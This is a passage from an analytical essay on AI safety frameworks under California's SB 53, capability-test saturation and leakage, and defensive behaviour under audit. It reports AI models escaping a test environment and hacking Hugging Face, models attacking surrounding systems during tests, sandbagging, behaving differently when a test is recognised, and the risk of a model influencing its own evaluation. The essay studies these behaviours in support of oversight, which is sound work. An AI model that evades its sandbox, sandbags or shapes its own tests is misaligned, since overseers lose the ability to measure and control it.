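In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the company had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from, for example, deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

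Much depends on how to read one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One column lists the safeguards for a model at this level, including protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, and adds no further condition. But a neighbouring column describes the risk that such a model could get around the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

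OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both abilities. It said its tests and experts had found no long-range autonomy in this model, though it also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxies. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

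The literal text better supports The Midas Project's reading, because the list of safeguards omits the condition. But OpenAI's reading fits the safeguard's apparent purpose, and the column's heading does call its contents "guidelines". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint left the legal question open.

Even without a ruling, the case shows a way to change what a framework requires without revising it. OpenAI put its narrower reading in a safety report for one model. If that was a material modification, rather than only a clarification, the company had to publish a modified framework and a justification. The law does not define the boundary between the two, and the company has an obvious interest in calling such a statement a clarification. American agencies made many of their rule changes through a similar exception for minor edits.

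This rewards some kinds of vague drafting more than others. Ambiguous wording gave OpenAI a defence, but it also gave the company's critics grounds for a complaint. Wording that leaves the decision to the company is safer for it. If the framework had promised "appropriate" safeguards, the Midas Project would have had no specific promise to point to. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from the dispute that the next framework should contain fewer definite requirements, and Anthropic's handling of its autonomy test in 2024 supports the same conclusion.

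### Does a separate legal document help?

OpenAI published its governance framework on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the complaint. It now designates this document, instead of the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. There is no evidence that the complaint prompted the new document, and the company also had European requirements to meet.

Keeping two documents may let lawyers hold the legal one stable while safety staff improve the voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic's record is consistent with this view, as it published five of the nine versions of its voluntary policy in the first seven months after it had a separate compliance document. The faster pace may have other causes, though, since models were improving quickly and several of the later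 versions tidied up the February rewrite. A developer that is free to revise its voluntary policy can also loosen it. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments, but it rewrote its voluntary policy less than eight weeks after the law took effect. By the company's account, the law's duty to justify changes applied to the compliance document rather than the voluntary policy, though Anthropic did publish its reasons for the rewrite.

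On the unfavourable view, the document the law enforces will be minimal and static, and OpenAI's two documents give this some support. The governance framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's biology thresholds almost word for word, under different names, but omits most of the consequences of reaching them. If a model reaches the Critical level, the April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The governance framework describes the same level of capability but does not require a halt. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations" and to no deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. It also has no specific counterpart to the safeguard at issue in the February complaint.

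It is too early to say whether the document is static, since it was only six months old in December 2026. OpenAI has committed to assessing it every 12 months and keeping it state of the art. But the duplicated thresholds could be a problem. Safety staff who improve a threshold in the Preparedness Framework must either persuade the legal department to change the other document too or let the two documents differ. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to treat the framework as a "living governance document rather than a static compliance filing", which suggests that some are tempted to treat it as a static filing.

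The voluntary documents may also fall under the law. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policies seem to fit that description whatever companies call them. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk. An Attorney General could try either argument, and a company that expected this would have reason to make its voluntary policy vaguer too.

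The law can also become outdated. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but SB 53's disclosure rules did not cover the incident. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors.

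The effect of the split will depend on which document the auditors use. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers the voluntary policy, so a reviewer will still compare that policy with what staff did, even though the law leaves Anthropic free to change it. Illinois's auditors will presumably start from the framework that state law requires. If that framework commits the developer only to appropriate measures, they will have little to check unless they also look at the internal procedures behind it, which contain the actual tests.

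## Do developers keep outdated capability tests?

Developers are mostly free to drop a test that no longer works, and Anthropic and OpenAI have often done so within months. They have also kept running some tests that models had already mastered, though usually alongside newer ones.

### How a test wears out

The most common problem is saturation, when models all score so high on a test that the result no longer separates safer models from more dangerous ones. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the new model's abilities and risks, that the model solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its existing cyber tests to track progress.

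Questions and answers also leak into the text that models learn from. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for leaks in a test of 500 real software faults for models to fix, in which OpenAI had one model question others about the test. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its official solution word for word. Models with web access can also come across answers during a test. In a corrected edition of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported 11 unintended solutions to problems in a web-search test. Correcting for them lowered the score only from 86.81% to 86.57%, so a leak doesn't always matter much.

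A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. There is less evidence that recognising a test distorts the results of capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging.

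Finally, the threat can change. Since Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, models have gone from chatting to browsing the web, running code and carrying out many steps alone. OpenAI built one new test after its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The new test used the hardest tasks from the hacking test involved in that incident, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI found that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and that Astra never did.

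### Tests that can only rule danger out

Most quick biology tests check for something a weapon-maker would need, such as knowledge of virology. A low score is reassuring because a model without that knowledge cannot be much help, but a high score shows only that the model has one of the many abilities needed.

Even a low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. On one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard software.

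This example, with invented numbers, shows how such a test becomes less useful. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and dangerous models pass the test 99% of the time. The share of harmless models that pass rises from 10% when the test is new to 95% two years later.

| | Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | Chance that a model is dangerous if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New test | 52% | 0.1% |
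| Same test two years later | 10% | 2% |

When the test is new, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 52%. Two years later, a pass leaves that chance at about 10%, so the developer learns almost nothing from it. A failure would still be informative, but fewer than 5% of models fail by then.

Anthropic has reached roughly this point in biology. It wrote in February 2026 that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing them is not a strong argument that the risk is high either. To get better evidence, the company supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which tests people on real laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

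The same thing happened with Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate AI research. The company could easily rule this out for models that scored below certain thresholds, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic then relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought powerful enough tools might already bring it close.

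This is not ossification, because Anthropic did not let an outdated test decide whether the model had crossed the higher threshold. Anthropic had promised to write the detailed report on sabotage risks required at that threshold whether or not the model had crossed it, and the other required safeguard was already in place. Treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold made the outdated test much less important. It also weakens a sceptic's possible objection that the company switched from a fixed score to its own employees' opinions just as a model reached the score.

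### How quickly tests age

METR measures a model's progress by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a test that stays fixed for a year will be used on models that can complete tasks about ten times as long as models could when the test was written (12 / 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 ≈ 10). After six months, the factor is about three.

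These figures come mostly from software tasks, and skill in biology may grow at a different rate. The figures also depend on estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the yearly growth factor between about 8 and 13.

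Tasks that are ten times as long are also not always ten times as hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Current models have horizons of many hours, so a tenfold increase in their horizon is a real gain.

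METR's tests have become outdated quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks on 29 January, with 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14. On 8 May, 99 days later, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published results from much longer tasks on 20 November, over six months later. METR had no auditor to satisfy, and measuring AI models is its main work. If METR needs half a year to update a test so that it can measure longer tasks, a developer's slowness in replacing its tests is weak evidence of ossification.

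### What the system cards show

The table lists what Anthropic and OpenAI did with tests that had stopped working well.

| Developer and test | Problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Cybench | Opus 4.6 scored about 100% in February 2026 | Still in use later that month for Sonnet 4.6; gone by July |
| Anthropic: tests of safeguards | Scores were nearing the maximum | New, more complex tests in February 2026 |
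| Anthropic: quick biology tests | Models passed most of them | At least one still in use in April 2026, alongside expert trials |
| Anthropic: AI research tasks | Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the limits | Still in use, but staff judgement carried more weight |
| Anthropic: SWE-bench Verified | Leaked answers and faulty problems | Still in the July 2026 system card |
| OpenAI: SWE-bench Verified | Leaked answers and faulty problems | OpenAI stopped reporting it by February 2026 |
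| OpenAI: ExploitBench | Astra scored 100%, and answers may have leaked | OpenAI built a version with newer software flaws |

Anthropic ran Cybench on Sonnet 4.6 after calling its cyber tests saturated. The test may still have been informative about Sonnet, which is a smaller model than Opus. The Opus 5 card has five cyber tests, two of them new, but not Cybench, so Anthropic dropped the test less than six months after calling it saturated.

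The biology tests lasted longer. Six automated tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reappeared later that year in the card for Opus 4.5. They covered written and image-based virology questions, evading the checks on DNA orders, general laboratory biology, creative biology and short computational tasks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the written virology tasks, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card. By July, Anthropic was also using two tests of more advanced work. One involves modelling and designing RNA sequences, and the other predicting whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will package properly.

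These older biology tests are the most likely to have outlived their usefulness. Keeping them probably did little harm, because Anthropic already treated its models as past the lower biology threshold and applied the required safeguards. The Opus 5 card similarly notes that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the safeguards are in place. An outdated test is more dangerous when a low score would exempt the developer from a safeguard it has not yet adopted.

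Some tests also remain useful after models have passed them. In one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, a model must make a program run faster, and the score has no fixed maximum. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, from the same online summaries, Opus 4.6 made the program 190 times faster and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster, so the task still clearly distinguished the two models.

The two developers disagreed most openly about SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks as a key part of one of the risk levels in its Preparedness Framework, so the benchmark was a safety test as well as a way to advertise coding skill. OpenAI later reviewed 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. If nobody could solve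 those, the highest score a model could legitimately get would be about 84%, and the best models already scored 80.9%. OpenAI grew suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible.

Anthropic continued to report the test but looked for the effects of memorisation. Mythos Preview still had a substantial lead over Opus 4.6 when Anthropic filtered out problems suspected of being memorised, however strict the filter. This is a reasonable defence of using the test to compare two models, but not of trusting the absolute score, because the filter leaves faulty problems in.

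A test can also become too easy to measure further progress by one developer's best model while it still distinguishes between another developer's models. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, its best model, had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, in which models write attacks that use known software flaws. On the same day, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed ExploitBench among the tests on which Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5.

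### Replacements wear out too

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder test called SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so at least about ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Models could pass some broken tasks because the tests that checked their work were too weak to catch incomplete repairs.

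If an auditor had made SWE-Bench Pro compulsory in February, developers would have had to keep using a faulty test. But a developer that switched tests every few months would have no long record of scores on any one test. OpenAI named no successor this time, and it hoped that experienced software developers would write new tests specifically for AI models.

Test makers can also repair a test instead of starting again. SWE-bench Verified is a repaired version of an earlier test, SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems and filter out the faulty ones, which produced the set of 500. METR's January revision was also a repair that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could cheat.

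### Why keep an old test?

Keeping an old test lets developers compare new models with earlier ones. Anthropic has repeated one trial in which people use a model to write a virology protocol and experts count the critical failures. Fewer failures mean a more helpful model. *Section 2* reports an average of 5.6 failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had done better than Opus 4.5 on the automated biology tests, so without the repeated trial Anthropic might have assumed that it was also more helpful to people.

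Old tests also catch old problems that return. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI checked that its safeguards still blocked every jailbreak, or way around them, from its earlier testing. If it had replaced those cases with new ones, it could not have told whether an old weakness had come back. Even a saturated capability test can reveal a problem. If every recent model scores 98% and the next one scores 60%, either the test setup is broken or the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and staff should find out which.

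Having to keep reporting results from the old test also makes it harder for a developer to choose a replacement just because it makes a model look safer. Otherwise, a company with five candidate tests could run its new model on all of them, adopt the one with the lowest score, and call the change an improvement.

These are all reasons to keep running an old test, but not to base decisions on it once a better one exists. A developer that runs both tests has not let its procedures ossify, although running both costs more.

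### Linking the old test to the new one

In an overlap run, a developer gives the old and new tests to the same models so that it can link the results. METR did this in January 2026, when it remeasured 14 of its 33 models with the revised tasks. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. Without the overlap, a reader would have seen 138 minutes for GPT-5 on the old test and 320 for Opus 4.5 on the new one, which makes Opus 4.5's time horizon look 2.3 times as long. When both models take the new test, it is 1.5 times as long.

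METR had also changed the software that ran its tests. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with the old and the new software. The software accounted for only a small part of the change. The choice of tasks mattered more and altered the overall trend as well as individual results. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

A developer could use the same method to carry a safety limit over to a new test. Suppose its framework requires output filters for any model that scores 60 or more on the old biology test. Staff give both tests to three earlier models, with these invented results:

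| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 30 |

Every 15 points on the old test correspond to 10 on the new one, so the equivalent limit on the new test is 30. A new model that scores 42 on the new test would have scored about 78 on the old one, and needs the filters. If the developer had instead set the new limit at 50, the model would not have needed them. Anyone with the table could see that 50 corresponds to 90 on the old test, and could say the developer had loosened the limit.

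Now suppose the developer waits until the old test is saturated. Its three latest models score 97, 98 and 97 on the old test and 35, 55 and 80 on the new one. An old score of 97 could match anything from 35 to 80, and no model scores near the old test's limit of 60, so the developer can't calculate the equivalent limit on the new test from these results. It has to run the new test on older models that scored near 60 on the old one.

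METR ran into this problem when it measured Opus 4.6, because its tests were nearly saturated (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Its estimate was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66. A new test linked to the old one through that model would have the same twelvefold uncertainty. METR also could not retest all of the older models, since some were no longer publicly available and others needed different software. A developer can avoid the availability problem by keeping its own old models.

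Leaked answers, like saturation, make the link between an old test and a new one unreliable. Recent models will have inflated scores on the old test, so the equivalent limit on the new test will come out too low. Links are also unreliable when the tests measure different abilities. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on the automated biology tests but worse in the expert trial, so no single table could convert one kind of result into the other.

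Even when the old and new tests are similar, three models' scores are unlikely to fall on a straight line. METR's revision lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% but raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. A developer needs several models on both sides of the limit and should test them while the old test can still distinguish between them.

### Why old tests stay in use

Audits would cause ossification if a developer had a better test ready but kept using the old one because an auditor wanted continuity or would be slow to approve the change. None of the cases above fits that description, and the developers' accounts suggest more ordinary causes.

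Often no better test exists. Anthropic says that restrictions on sensitive information limit its understanding of who might build biological weapons and which abilities would matter to them. Developers also can't simply have a model write the next test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

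Better tests also take a lot of work. Each evaluation on METR's January tasks involved about 1,000 runs and usually took at least one to two weeks. METR prefers to set a task's difficulty by having skilled people attempt it, but it had done so for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the difficulty of the others. A 30-hour task would take each person most of a working week.

Fast releases leave less time for such work. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used the new model to fix problems in the software used to test it, which the company acknowledged could let a misaligned model influence its own evaluation. Anthropic may also skip slow work such as expert trials for models that are not its most capable, reasoning that the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

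No source shows that an audit caused a developer to keep an outdated capability test. This is weak evidence that audits are harmless, since there have been so few, and a company might not admit to keeping a test for an auditor's convenience. The outside reviews so far did not simply repeat old tests. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, for example, it used its established time horizons and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures, and an audit's findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Auditors who worked that way would press developers to update their tests.

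Problems are more likely if auditors ask for fixed pass marks on the newer, less standardised tests. In one expert exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would count as crossing it. An auditor could reasonably make the same complaint. If Anthropic then named a number of days, outsiders could hold it to that number, but Anthropic would have to explain any later change to the exercise that made the number easier or harder to reach.

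## Do audited organisations prefer methods they can defend to methods that work?

An auditor who wants a fixed pass mark may push a developer towards tests that have one, even if a test with less clear-cut results would reveal more about the danger. Studies of managers, doctors and accountants suggest that people do choose methods they can defend over methods that work better. But few of these studies separate the effect of outside review from other pressures, and none concerns AI.

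### What a reviewer can check

Suppose a developer tells its auditor that a new model scored 41 on a biology test where the limit is 60. The auditor can look up the limit, rerun the test and compare the numbers without knowing any biology. Checklists are just as easy to audit, and a named standard is even easier, because the auditor may have used it with other clients.

Suppose the developer reports that six virologists spent two weeks with the model and were not worried by it. The auditor can confirm that they took part. To judge their conclusion, the auditor would need to know what they tried, what they might have missed, and whether six other virologists would have agreed. An unfamiliar technique is even harder to judge, because the auditor has no earlier case to compare it with.

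This matters more if the reviewer knows little about AI. Homewood and colleagues compared the kinds of firm that could do compliance reviews. They rated the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) high on experience of such reviews but low on AI expertise, and rated evaluation firms such as METR the other way round. For more ambitious reviews they suggest a Big Four firm working with AI specialists, but for the simplest kind they suggest a Big Four firm alone, which would have good reason to prefer the score.

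### Managers and doctors

In *C. Y. A.*, the best-known survey of self-protective choices at work, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) call a decision defensive if a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but deliberately picks another for self-protection. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. About 80% admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

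These figures rely on what managers were willing to admit, so the true numbers may be higher. They also cover much more than fear of reviewers. Of the examples managers gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict, mostly with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to superiors. To avoid a confrontation, one manager decided not to move a senior member of staff who was damaging the team. The survey did not measure audits, so it shows that defensive decisions are common but not that review causes them.

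Managers in the study reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams treated mistakes as something to learn from instead of looking for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31) and could not show which caused which. In a later experiment, *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) asked 315 managers to respond to imaginary scenarios. Defensive decisions became more common when people felt unsafe admitting mistakes and their leader also seemed inauthentic. If the same is true at AI developers, the effect of an audit will depend partly on how managers treat people whose new tests go wrong.

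Research on doctors bears more directly on the effect of outside scrutiny. Defensive medicine means making clinical choices to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, such as ordering a scan the patient probably doesn't need. In a 2003 survey of 824 Pennsylvania physicians, nine out of ten doctors in six high-risk specialties said they did this, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005). That figure doesn't measure how often they did it, since a doctor who ordered one unnecessary scan all year could truthfully say yes.

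The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber measured how much care the threat of a lawsuit adds. American military personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue if they are treated at a civilian hospital. Because the two kinds of hospital may differ in other ways, Frakes and Gruber used retirees and family members, who can sue in either place, as a comparison. They also studied the closure of some base hospitals, which moved many personnel to places where they could sue. Both methods gave about the same answer. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that spending on hospital inpatients was about 5% lower when they could not sue, and that they had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients fared worse, though they did not consider this conclusive.

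Almost every doctor in a risky specialty may practise defensive medicine, yet it may account for only a small part of hospital spending. Defensive doctors mostly add tests, where an extra scan is easier to justify than a missing one. This supports the earlier guess that an audited AI developer would add new tests while keeping the old ones. The extra care may also protect the doctor. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* reports that higher-spending physicians face fewer malpractice claims. However, a lawsuit usually follows harm to a patient, whereas an auditor also checks work that went well.

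### Accountants under inspection

Financial auditors are a closer parallel because inspectors routinely check their work, as they would check the work of AI developers. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) examines a selection of each firm's audits and reports the deficient ones.

Accounting firms have spent heavily on data analytics, software that searches a client's records for anything unusual. But many auditors hesitate to rely on it because they don't know what an inspector will think. *Auditing with data and analytics* (Emett, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the worry was justified. Experienced auditors acted as outside reviewers, half of them seeing an audit that used analytics and half a traditional one. The results of both audits gave the same statistical assurance, but the reviewers rated the analytics audit lower because it seemed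 to have taken less effort.

In a second experiment, the reviewers first read a speech by a respected auditor. One version stressed effort and the other stressed doing the right procedures well, without mentioning analytics. Reviewers who read the second version rated the two audits about equally, so a single speech was enough to remove the bias, at least for the length of the experiment. In Journal of Accountancy's *Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality* (2020), Emett concluded that, for now, firms are likely to meet some resistance to a new method that is cheaper but only as good as the old one, so it has to be visibly better. A developer with a quicker biology test might face the same problem.

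In *Enhancing Auditors' Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk*, Cao, Duh and colleagues (2022) studied the people under review rather than the reviewers. Of the studies here, it best isolates the threat of inspection. They told Big Four auditors that the risk of inspection was either high or low, and prompted some to think of ability as fixed and others to think of it as something people can develop. A high risk of inspection made auditors rely less on analytics if they had been prompted to see ability as fixed, and more if they had been prompted to see it as something people can develop. These opposite responses to the same threat are hard to square with a simple theory that auditors under inspection prefer defensible methods.

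Interviews give a gloomier picture. *PCAOB Inspections* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews with auditors, collected between 2012 and 2017. Respondents thought inspection had improved audits but had also led to excessive documentation, a box-ticking approach that discouraged critical thinking, and efforts to manage the impression they made on inspectors. In Australia, Robyn Moroney and colleagues interviewed 11 audit partners and four regulators in 2012–13. According to Monash Business School's *Regulator's tough love is a slippery slope*, firms had introduced more compulsory checklists to make their compliance visible. The auditors had understood the regulator to mean that inspectors would assume they had skipped any step they had not documented. An auditor's doubts about a client's story are hard to document, so that rule favours work that is easier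 to record.

People who dislike being inspected have a motive to describe inspection as pointless, so these accounts need checking against what firms do. Aobdia's *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* found that firms put more effort into an audit after inspectors criticised it, and into other audits by the same office or partner. But after an audit passed, effort and the quality of the client's financial reporting declined, in several cases towards the level needed to pass. Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* studied large firms' inspections of their own audits. Staff could often predict which audits the firm would inspect, and concentrated their effort on those. Reporting quality seems to have improved in the inspection year, so at least some of that effort was useful.

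There is also evidence that more frequent inspection means better work. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares small and midsize firms that the PCAOB inspects every year with those it inspects every three years. The firms inspected yearly did better audits and charged more for them. The two groups differed to begin with, because firms with more public clients get yearly inspections, but the result held in matched comparisons and among firms that had switched schedules.

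Inspection results are not a reliable measure of quality either. IFAC's *Do Audit Inspections Improve Audit Quality* explains that inspectors mostly check whether auditors ran suitable tests and documented their conclusions, and that criticism on those grounds does not imply that the accounts were wrong. The number of deficient audits that inspectors found at the Big Four fell sharply between 2024 and 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of this being random variation at 1 in 14,000, but does not establish whether the audits improved or the inspections changed. Outsiders still cannot tell which happened after more than two decades of inspections, so they will probably have similar trouble interpreting the first audits of AI developers.

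The accounting research supports a modest version of the theory. Reviewers sometimes mark down a good method for a bad reason, and people under review do extra work to please them. Nobody has shown that inspection makes the work worse overall, and some evidence suggests that inspection improves it.

### Turning a framework into a checklist

A compliance review of an AI developer could encourage defensible methods by how it turns the developer's safety framework into something a reviewer can score. In the control framework, one of the approaches Homewood and colleagues describe, the company or a consultancy it hires lists what must be true for each promise in the safety framework to hold. It then finds or designs controls, which are specific measures that help make those things true, and puts them in place before the review. The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls and notes any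 failures.

In their made-up example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the company releases a model. A safety case is a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The objective becomes five controls:

- two named staff who monitor the safety case
- a procedure for escalating incidents
- a system for sorting user feedback
- a quarterly review of threats
- a meeting after each release

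The reviewer marks each one yes or no.

A company could get five yeses for a safety case that is wrong. The controls only test whether certain activities took place, which doesn't establish that the argument is still true, as the objective requires. The two monitors might not know enough to spot the error, and the quarterly review might go through the same list of threats every time.

Staff find specific controls easier to follow than vague promises, and a reviewer can point to the exact control that failed. Homewood and colleagues recommend control frameworks for all but the simplest reviews. They also warn that rigid controls could make a company slower to respond to new risks.

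They want companies to make their commitments more precise, because the box-ticking they warn about comes from vagueness. If almost any behaviour would satisfy a commitment, checking it is pointless. The accountants had the opposite problem, with requirements so detailed that they could meet them without thinking. A developer that keeps adding detail to fix vague commitments may end up with the accountants' problem.

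A company can tell reviewers precisely when it must reconsider its methods, and who must do it, without fixing the methods themselves. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions. Homewood and colleagues suggest making this an if-then commitment by stating the conditions under which Anthropic would do so. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". Homewood and colleagues would prefer it to name the sources it will learn from, how it will choose new measures and who is responsible for adopting them.

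Homewood and colleagues also suggest grading the maturity of each process, which could reward improvement directly. But companies often aim only for the third of the five levels. The sample scale for forecasting when models will reach a threshold includes updating old forecasts in light of new information, such as a model saturating a benchmark, only from the fourth level, so a company could reach the third with an outdated forecast.

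We mostly have to infer whether AI developers already choose tests because they are easy to justify. Anthropic has tended to do the opposite. It stopped naming specific tests in its policy, and it relied on its staff's judgement when Opus 4.6 reached the limits on its AI research tests. An accountant would find that judgement hard to accept. But Anthropic had no routine audit to prepare for when it made these choices, so they are weak evidence of what an audited company would do.

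### A question set or a red team?

Suppose a developer must choose between two ways to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It can use a fixed set of 300 questions, or pay six virologists to spend two weeks red-teaming the model, which means trying to get dangerous help from it and following up on whatever looks promising. The figures here and below are invented.

| | Fixed question set | Expert red-teaming |
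|---|---|---|
| Cost | Expensive to write, cheap to run again | 480 hours of expert time for each model |
| Repeatability | Nearly the same score every time | Depends on who the experts are and what they try |
| Coverage | Only what the writers thought to ask | Can follow up surprises, but there is time for only a few routes |
| Ease of audit | The auditor can rerun it and check the score | The auditor has to judge the experts' choices and reasoning |

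The question set does better on every criterion except coverage, which is the one that matters if the danger lies somewhere the question writers did not look.

Suppose a manager has to choose between the standard question set and the six-person red team. Out of 100 dangerous models, the question set would miss 40 and the red team would miss 15, and each miss leads to harm. After a miss, the manager gets the blame 20% of the time if they used the question set, because everybody accepted that test, and 60% of the time if they relied on the judgement of six people.

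- Question set: 40 × 0.2 = 8 times blamed
- Red team: 15 × 0.6 = 9 times blamed

A manager who cared only about blame would pick the question set, although it misses more than twice as many dangerous models. If the chance of blame after a red-teaming miss fell from 60% to 40%, the manager would be blamed only six times and would switch to red-teaming. Artinger and colleagues recommend this kind of change, in which organisations reward people for how well they make decisions rather than for how the decisions turn out. Here, that again requires a reviewer who knows the subject well enough to tell good red-teaming from bad.

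Reviewers won't always favour the number, either. If they judge quality by effort, as the reviewers in the analytics experiments did, 480 hours of virologists' time will look more impressive than a script that runs overnight. A question set that every recent model passes is also hard to defend to anyone who knows this.

The developer could use both methods. It could commit to bringing in the virologists whenever a model scores above 40 on the questions, giving them the model without its usual safeguards, and answering each of their concerns in writing. An auditor with no training in biology could check that it had taken each step. The developer could also have two groups of experts work separately on the same model. If their conclusions differed widely, it would know not to rely too heavily on either. The auditor would still not know whether the virologists were any good, which is a question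 for an adequacy review.

### When the fixed rule is better

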